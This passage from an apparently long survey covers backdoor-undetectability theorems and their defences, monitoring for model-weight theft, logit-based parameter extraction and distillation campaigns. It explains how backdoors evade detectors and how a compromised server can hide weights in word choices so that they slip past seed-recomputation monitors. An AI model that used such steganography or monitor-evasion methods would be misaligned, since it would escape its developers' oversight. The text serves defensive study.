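The white-box theorems are narrower and cover two kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on top of a layer of random cosine functions. The other is a similar network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The first theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the second assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many noisy variables.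 Under those assumptions, no efficient tester can identify the backdoored model, even with all the weights and the training data. The attacker can also run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses, so an auditor who checked the program and the data would miss the attack.

The proofs show that a detector would solve a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve efficiently. In the white-box case, the problem is to tell whether a long list of numbers is random or hides a certain pattern. The proof gives a way to turn any such list into a model that is clean if the list is random and backdoored if it isn't. Running a working detector on the model would therefore reveal whether the list is random. For the Fourier-feature models, solving this problem would undermine much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The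 spectral method of Tran and colleagues has to fail on these backdoors for the same reason.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, but only if honest developers obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two equally long programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. For language models, the proof also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

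Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to obfuscate models because it protects trade secrets and private training data. But they call their constructions purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use in practice. An auditor could also refuse to approve a model that arrived obfuscated.

Two papers from 2026 prove results for networks closer to those people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved a white-box result for pre-trained image classifiers, but the clean models in their comparison are copies with random noise added to the weights, not classifiers as developers normally release them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on the tester's computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks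 under three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. Their backdoor also differs in kind, because it lets the attacker change an input a great deal while the output stays almost the same.

If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, no tester has an advantage much above $\sqrt{m/n}$ in telling backdoored models from honest ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that turns 10,000 numbers into 100, that is about 0.1, which still leaves the tester a small edge. The tester can't do better because honest models of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, and nobody can find these pairs efficiently. A backdoored model has almost the same weights as an honest one, and differs mainly in that the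 attacker knows some of the pairs in advance.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 Fourier-feature result, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reached a negative result without cryptography in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their set-up, clean training examples come from a distribution $P_0$, and an attacker may replace a share $\gamma$ of them with examples from another distribution $P_b$. The detector gets the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker interfered.

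They then make the detector's job easier by giving it the whole training set and exact knowledge of $P_0$. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector is wrong half the time on some pair of distributions. This result, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem, holds even if clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap. White-box access doesn't help, because the weights can't contain more information about the poisoning than the training set that produced them.

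The exception is a small "alphabet", their term for the set of possible training examples. If the alphabet has $|\mathcal{X}|$ members and the two distributions may overlap by up to $\beta$, a detector with error rate $\alpha$ needs a training set of at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

If clean examples are spread evenly over the alphabet and the attacker draws from a secret thousandth of it, the detector can notice the concentration only when examples start to repeat. The square root arises because the number of examples this takes is roughly the square root of the secret set's size.

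With an error rate of 10 per cent and an overlap of 0.001, the minimum is about $10^{3697}$ for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and about $10^{248}$ for texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. It is about 60 for Iris, a table of flower measurements with about two million possible rows.

A training set above the minimum may still be too small. Pichler and colleagues prove that detection is possible, for a detector with the training set and $P_0$, if

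$$N > \frac{|\mathcal{X}|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}|}{\alpha}$$

With ten possible examples and a tenth of the data poisoned, this guarantee requires about 27,000 training examples. For the Iris dataset, which has 150 examples, it requires about $4 \times 10^{15}$. It is therefore useful only for tiny problems.

### Why detectors can still work

The cryptographic theorems and the no-free-lunch theorem are both worst-case results, but they differ in whether the attacker or the detector goes first. In the cryptographic results, the attacker goes first, using one method of planting backdoors that defeats every efficient detector. The no-free-lunch theorem lets the attacker choose data to defeat a detector that is already fixed, so a detector can still do well against attackers who haven't prepared for it. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection works in specific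 cases, and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. BAIT, for example, assumes that the attacker wants one fixed message. Pichler and colleagues also note that almost all published defences lack false-positive rates for clean models.

The cryptographic theorems assume that the attacker builds the model, as a dishonest supplier could. Someone who can only slip poisoned documents into a developer's training data has far less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning data can probably be detected, because spectral methods work well on them. The theorems should therefore worry the buyer of an open-weight model more than a developer who trains its own.

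None of the white-box theorems covers a transformer language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. Someone may still prove that some backdoors in such models can't be detected. The detectors described earlier succeeded because the backdoors in their tests had side effects, such as memorised triggers or unusual activations. A clean scan is therefore evidence against backdoors with the side effects that the scanner looks for, but it can't certify that a model has no backdoor.

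### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer might hope to remove an undetectable backdoor by retraining the model. That may fail, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved in 2022 that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it exactly as it was. (A buyer who tried to retrain such a network would at least notice that nothing had changed.)

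Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proposed another approach, which they compare to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The defender asks the suspect model about random inputs, rather than the input that matters, and uses its answers to work out the answer for that input.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose the program works modulo 100, so it keeps only the last two digits, and the user wants 27 + 45. The user picks a random number, perhaps 60, and asks for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. The user then has the program add those two answers, which gives 72, the correct result. The program never receives the original question, so an error planted there does no harm. Each of the three calls has a 15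 per cent chance of failing, so all three are right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true quantity is close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the input of interest, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the answers to that input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few corrupted answers. The attacker can't corrupt many random points without making the model inaccurate overall, and the defender can easily check overall accuracy.

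This defence needs only black-box access, even against a backdoor that full access to the weights wouldn't reveal, but it also needs knowledge of the task. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved that it works for quantities close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in the correct answers to a chatbot's questions. Extrapolation also magnifies errors. With 1,000 input variables, the basic linear method needs a model that is usually 20,000 times more accurate than the answer the defender wants. A second method works with a less accurate model, but it assumes that the noise in the true data is harmless. The researchers call their results preliminary.

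Random smoothing, an older defence, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. The 2022 paper showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's alterations are small compared with the defender's. But an attacker who prepares for smoothing can corrupt the model's answers on every input near a chosen one. The linear method avoids this problem because it can query the model anywhere in the input space.

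### When a defender can recognise the trigger

The undetectability theorems concern a model that the tester examines before the attacker has used the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They define defence as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
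2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The class is defendable if the defender wins with high probability. This is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, $f$ and $f^*$ could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

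If the defender has unlimited computing power, whether a class of functions is defendable depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. A class with VC dimension $d$ is defendable if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether it agrees with the suspect on the current input. Repeating this with new samples and taking a vote makes the check more reliable. A rare backdoor is hard to find with random prompts, but it also seldom affects the samples, so the new functions tend to give the original function's answer, which makes the backdoor easier to recognise once the trigger arrives.

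This strategy uses only inputs and outputs, but the general version takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for small logical circuits, which can represent almost any practical computation. The defender then fails even when given the circuit's full description and the trigger.

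Decision trees are one case where internal access can make defence faster. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that an ordinary input ends at least that deep is at most about one in a million. A rare backdoor needs a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and the original is unlikely to have one at a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can therefore flag inputs that end at very deep leaves, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

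This is harder to extend to other models. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input. Yet each part of the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a detector that looked for unusual activity in each part separately would find nothing. Lasnier and colleagues raised a similar worry about the Gaperon models, whose triggers seem to work through parts that the models also use for ordinary French and German.

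Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their impossibility proof, although a trained model may be obscure in a looser sense. They also point out that access to the training process might be enough to expose a trigger hidden in the finished model. In their proof, a defender who had one secret value from the construction could easily recognise the trigger. A developer can keep a record of its training run to help expose triggers, but a buyer who has only the weights can't reconstruct that record.

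## How can a developer notice that its weights are being taken?

The developer has white-box access to its own model, whether a thief copies the weight files or works out parameters from queries. It needs that access mainly to rerun the model, and rarely to study the activations.

### Files leaving the network

Copying a model's weights leaves no trace in its activations, so the developer has to monitor who opens the weight files and what data leaves its network. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights identifies 38 ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five levels of security. Level one should stop amateurs, level three should stop criminal gangs or insiders, and level five should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable attackers.

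*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses these levels and gives examples of theft that does not involve the running model. A malicious employee can use valid credentials to copy the weights to outside storage. A fine-tuning job can leave the weights in a folder that anyone on the cluster can read. A thief who copies an encrypted backup then needs to steal only the key, which is tiny. The defences are ordinary computer security measures, such as short-lived credentials, a log of every restored backup and separate permissions for training and serving.

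The size of the weights helps the defender. Sending $S$ bytes over a connection that carries $B$ bits per second takes $8S/B$ seconds. For a terabyte, which would hold 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, the times are:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
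| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

In the top rows of the table, the thief has all the weights before anyone has read the alert. Near the bottom, staff have weeks or years to notice, and the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it. Anthropic limits outgoing data in this way, according to Rinberg and colleagues. The limit has to cover the whole data centre, because 10,000 compromised servers could each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. A thief can also quantise the weights first, and storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen would divide every time in the table by four.

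However, a company that sells access to a model can't set the limit below its customers' traffic. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a terabyte of answers a day, or about 93 megabits per second. A thief who controls the servers that produce those answers could send out the weights inside the answers in about a day.

### Hiding weights in answers

A simple pattern filter would catch weights sent as long strings of digits. A better filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. But the thief can keep perplexity low by choosing only among words that have high probability under the model. Suppose the model gives "large" and "big" about the same probability. A compromised server can write "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer can read the bit. A thousand such choices carry 125 bytes in text that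 still reads normally.

Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem showing that, if one-way functions exist, then for any efficient test there is a way to hide data so that the test flags the messages carrying it hardly more often than it flags honest ones. The amount of data that can be hidden depends on how unpredictable the honest messages are. A defender who only reads the outgoing text is therefore in a weak position, but a developer can make its own model's answers far more predictable to itself, which leaves less room for hidden data.

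### Running the model again

The randomness in a model's answers comes from a seed, a starting number from which software generates all the other random numbers. Many systems use the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random number $g_i$ to each logit $\ell_i$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces 0.3, 1.8 and −0.2. The totals are 2.3, 2.8 and −0.2, so the server should write the second token. A trusted machine with the same weights, prompt and seed will reach the same answer. If the server wrote the first token instead, that token was 0.5 short of winning, and the developer needs an explanation.

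Sometimes a mismatch has an innocent explanation. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can change with the number of requests a server is handling, so two runs can produce slightly different logits even when nobody has tampered with either. If the two highest totals are 2.800 and 2.801, rounding alone can swap their order. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98 per cent of tokens still matched between the original run and the check. When they didn't match, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Their score, Token-DiFR, is the amount by which the written token's total fell short of the highest total in the check.

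Rinberg and colleagues build a monitoring system on this idea:

1. A secure log records every prompt and answer, with the seed and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks answers from the log at random.
3. It reads each prompt and answer in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position, and works out which token the seed should have produced there.
4. It scores every mismatch by how plausibly rounding could have caused it.

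Reading a finished answer is typically three to ten times as efficient as writing one, and the developer doesn't need to check every answer. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The system rests on strong assumptions. The log must be complete, the verification server must be clean, and the thief must not know which answers that server will check. The thief also must not be able to choose the seeds, because a server could then hide data in the choice of seed while every answer passed the check.

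The researchers measure how much a thief could still get out by counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position. If it accepts $|A_t|$ tokens at position $t$, that position can carry at most $\log_2|A_t|$ bits. If 98 positions in 100 allow one token and the other two allow two, the hundred tokens can carry at most 2 bits, compared with about 1,660 if the thief could write any of 100,000 tokens at every position. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, they report that less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity remained, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

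The false-positive rate is less clear. It is below 0.01 in the paper's abstract but 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower, in the body. The rate applies to each token, so the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest answer of 500 tokens is about 5 per cent at the lower rate and 99 per cent at the higher one.

### Adding up weak evidence

Even at the lower rate, a busy service would produce false alarms all day. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine scores from many tokens into a decision. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 system classes as "dangerous", meaning that the seed makes it implausible and its logit also ranks low. The rule flagged nearly every stream of honest answers. It also missed every stream from one of the paper's attacks,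 which used only tokens with high logits, which the system classes as "suspicious". A suspicious token can carry up to three bits, so the 0.5 per cent limit can hold only if somebody also acts on an unusual number of suspicious tokens.

Their alternative treats each answer as a small bet against the server's honesty. The developer first checks 125 honest answers to see how often they contain a mismatch too wide for rounding to explain easily, and sets a cautious upper limit $q$ on that rate. Monitoring starts with evidence of 1, and each new answer multiplies it by

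$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses from earlier answers. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 4. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 4.6, and one without multiplies it by 0.6. If 10 per cent of answers contain mismatches, the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. If half of them do, the evidence typically passes 200 after ten or eleven answers.

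The monitor runs seven versions of this bet, each with a different definition of a wide mismatch, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. By a theorem about such bets, an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating $q$ raises this limit to 1 per cent. The guarantee holds only if the server was honest when the developer measured $q$, and if customers' prompts and the serving software have stayed the same since.

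Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers. The seed-blind attacker sees the logits but not the random numbers, so it can't tell which of its choices will look odd. The seed-aware attacker sees both, and departs from the correct token only where the runner-up was almost tied with it. The table shows the seed-aware attack at the highest rate tested, with detection measured over 250 answers.

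| Model | Seed-blind: typical number of answers before the alarm | Seed-aware: hidden bits per token | Seed-aware: streams detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every seed-blind stream and raised no false alarms. But all 1,000 honest streams for each model were reshuffled from the same 250 answers, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be with 1,000 independent streams. The last two models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. They produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two, which gave the attacker more mismatches to hide among. The researchers suspect that the extra mismatches occur because rounding sometimes changes which sub-networks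 a token passes through, but four models are too few to settle that.

A bigger calibration set would probably help. With 125 answers and seven bets, the allowance is about 5.6 per cent even for a kind of mismatch that never occurred in honest traffic. With 10,000 answers, it would be about 0.07 per cent.

Stealing all the weights at the undetected rates would be slow. If a token is about four bytes of text, a terabyte of answers a day at 0.030 bits per token would leak a terabyte of weights in about three years. But a thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key. At the same rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test.

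More repeatable computation would shrink this channel further. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5 per cent of points. When they ran a Llama model on their own machines, its answers branched at only 0.2 per cent of points. Karvonen and colleagues note that, on fixed hardware, software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of the variation. The developer could then treat any mismatch as suspicious.

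### Activation hashes

All these checks compute the model's activations but use only the final logits. Some other methods compare the activations themselves. They were designed mainly for customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company and want to check that the company is running the model it advertises.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host record the 128 largest activations from the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. To save space, the host stores a polynomial that passes through the recorded points instead of the points themselves. For example, if positions 2 and 4 hold the values 5 and 9, the line $y = 1 + 2x$ passes through both, so the host stores only the numbers 1 and 2. A checker runs the model again, finds the positions of the largest activations, and compares the values there with those the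 polynomial gives. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of what the full activations would need.

The main comparison counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in at most 28. A hidden instruction added to the prompt changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. With the threshold at 38, TOPLOC made no errors. Ong and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing their own error statistics, so TOPLOC might make some errors in a fresh test, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They expect small changes to a prompt or a light fine-tune to be much harder to detect.

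Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activation vector by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. Activation-DiFR detected a model quantised to four bits from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. Both achieved an AUROC above 0.999, counting only false-positive rates up to 1 per cent. In the hardest comparison with TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR needed about 7 bytes per token to reach similar accuracy, while TOPLOC needed 32.

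Neither method can detect weights hidden in the choice of words. The compromised server computes the correct activations, swaps "large" for "big", and continues generating from the altered text. A checker who runs the model on that text gets the same activations. Karvonen and colleagues say that hashes of activations show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it chose the words. For this kind of theft, checking activations therefore adds nothing to recomputing the tokens from the seed. It is useful for detecting other faults, such as a server that runs altered weights.

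### Working out parameters from answers

A thief who can't reach the developer's machines has to rely on queries. Carlini and colleagues found a model's width by counting the independent directions in its logits. To see why this works, suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its unembedding matrix is

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

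Three prompts produce the final vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Multiplying each by the matrix gives the logits (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (−1, 3, 2, −5). An outsider who sees only the logits can check that doubling the first list and subtracting the second gives the third. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, because every possible final vector is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The outsider can conclude that the model's width is 2.

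Real logits contain rounding errors, so the attacker measures how much the lists vary along each independent direction and looks for a sharp drop from one direction to the next. Carlini and colleagues found the width to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The attacker can recover $W_U$ only up to a linear transformation. For example, doubling every number in $W_U$ and halving every final vector would leave the logits unchanged, so the attacker could not tell the two versions apart by querying the model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, $W_U$ has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 2 per cent of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below.

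OpenAI's interface returned only five log-probabilities at a time, so the researchers rebuilt the full logits by adding a bias to chosen tokens. Let $R$ be the most likely token and $i$ a token of interest. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$, which pushes it into the top five, and reads the log-probabilities $y_R$ and $y_i$. Each equals the token's adjusted logit minus the same unknown amount, so that amount cancels:

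$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Each query reveals four logits this way. To find that a model's width is 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 logits for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes about a million queries.

| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
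| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers didn't extract the matrices of the last three models, to keep those weights secure. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000.

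The developer could notice this attack in its request log, which would contain about a million queries that each adjust a few logits and ask for log-probabilities. A detector of suspicious queries could look for that pattern, although Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded such detectors. Studying activations wouldn't help, because the interface adds the logit bias after the last layer. Thousands of queries with the same prompt and different biases therefore produce the same activations, apart from rounding.

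### What interfaces still expose

It is easier to remove the features that the attack needs. Hiding log-probabilities alone isn't enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model writes that token, then infer the logit from the bias required. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. Providers can remove the bias feature, forbid its use together with log-probabilities, or replace it with a list of banned tokens. By 2026 major providers had removed or restricted it, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Many have also cut back on log-probabilities. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues report that in August 2026 Anthropic's main interface had no field for them, OpenAI's feature list for GPT-5.6 didn't mention them, and Google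 had marked them for removal in Gemini 3.x. Restricting log-probabilities also makes it harder for an accomplice to decode data hidden in answers, although a slower code could work from the text alone.

Providers that offer log-probabilities still risk revealing details of a model's architecture. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* presents a method that recovers a model's width, depth and parameter count, and needs less access to probabilities than any earlier method for finding the width. A thief can't run a model with this information alone.

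Fuller outputs reveal more about a model's internals. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a complete list of next-token probabilities reveals the model's final hidden vector, up to a linear transformation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers further parameters of the output layer. It works on models that rescale the final vector to a standard size, because their outputs then lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, whose shape depends on those parameters. If the final vector has 4,096 entries, the ellipsoid has about 8.4 million unknown coefficients, so an attacker would need roughly that many complete lists. Those queries would recover only part of one layer, and a thief who mainly wants the model's abilities can get many of them by distillation instead.

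## Can a developer recognise distillation in its own traffic?

A distiller has to send its questions to the developer's service, so the developer has a record of every request and the account that sent it. However, the distiller's requests are hard to tell apart from other users' requests.

Distillers and honest customers both want good answers to useful questions, so their prompts can look alike. Anthropic gives an example, similar to the prompts it found in distillation campaigns, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. A consultancy might send the same prompt for legitimate work. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

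Collecting answers in bulk can also be innocent. A university that tests Claude on 50,000 exam questions produces repetitive, high-volume traffic without training a model. Developers also sometimes authorise customers to distil for specialised fields such as the life sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026). Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as an industry-standard technique and distilling from closed models as a long-standing grey area. Its example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which distilled from OpenAI. When asked about this in court, Musk answered by describing what AI companies generally do.

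Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes the breach as contractual. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each decided that Chinese firms had broken their terms of service by training competing models on the answers. A developer therefore needs to know who is sending requests and why, but the text of a request seldom shows either.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's February report, which Toner calls the most detailed of those the three companies had released, named three firms.

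| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that identified the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and signs from its infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

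Request metadata is information that accompanies a request but isn't part of its text. In DeepSeek's case, other evidence had linked the accounts to each other. They sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to notice. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms.

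Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Early detection matters because a developer can limit what the student model learns only while the student's maker is still collecting answers.

Anthropic found this evidence in its server and billing records and in the pattern of the prompts, not in Claude's activations. It says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it describes the kinds of evidence without publishing the records.

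Campaigns vary in size. Google reported one that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That is less than 1 per cent of MiniMax's total, so an alarm based on volume alone could catch MiniMax's campaign but miss the smaller one.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused firms. The agencies date the campaigns to at least late 2024 and put the total at billions of tokens. They recommend that developers watch for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. Because the campaigns also spread their requests over several providers, the agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers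 to compare what they find.

Some of the advisory's details call for caution. It says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. Anyone can download that model's weights and run it privately, which would leave OpenAI with no traffic to monitor.

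OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning, which the models write before their final answers and OpenAI withholds from customers. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

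All the accusations against the Chinese firms come from their American competitors and the US government. The accusations are most persuasive where several independent signals agree, as they did for MiniMax. Showing that a large coordinated operation took place is easier than showing that a particular company ran it.

### Stopping the data from leaving

A developer that finds a distillation campaign can close the accounts behind it. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, sometimes a whole network at once, according to the Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026). Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a report on a Chinese financial site.

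The developer can also make its answers less useful for training a student model, even if it has not identified the distiller. Both companies have concentrated on making the reasoning less useful. In Anthropic's tests, as 许 reports them, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent.

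The companies' published figures mostly measure this kind of prevention. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens extracted. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures from internal tests, in which attackers trying to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

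OpenAI's figure measures how often an attack on the model works, and Anthropic's is an estimate from real traffic, so neither shows what share of distillation campaigns the company detects. Anthropic calls its evidence early, and its estimate would presumably miss whatever an unnoticed distiller is still collecting. Protecting the reasoning also leaves the final answers and summaries available, and the student that learned from summaries still scored 71.8 per cent. Its score before training on any of Claude's output would show how much it had gained. To keep ordinary answers from becoming training data, a developer still has to recognise who is collecting them.

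These defences can harm honest customers and reduce the developer's revenue. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the model's reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run longer. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer whose request is refused can at least complain. Anthropic says that it gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away.

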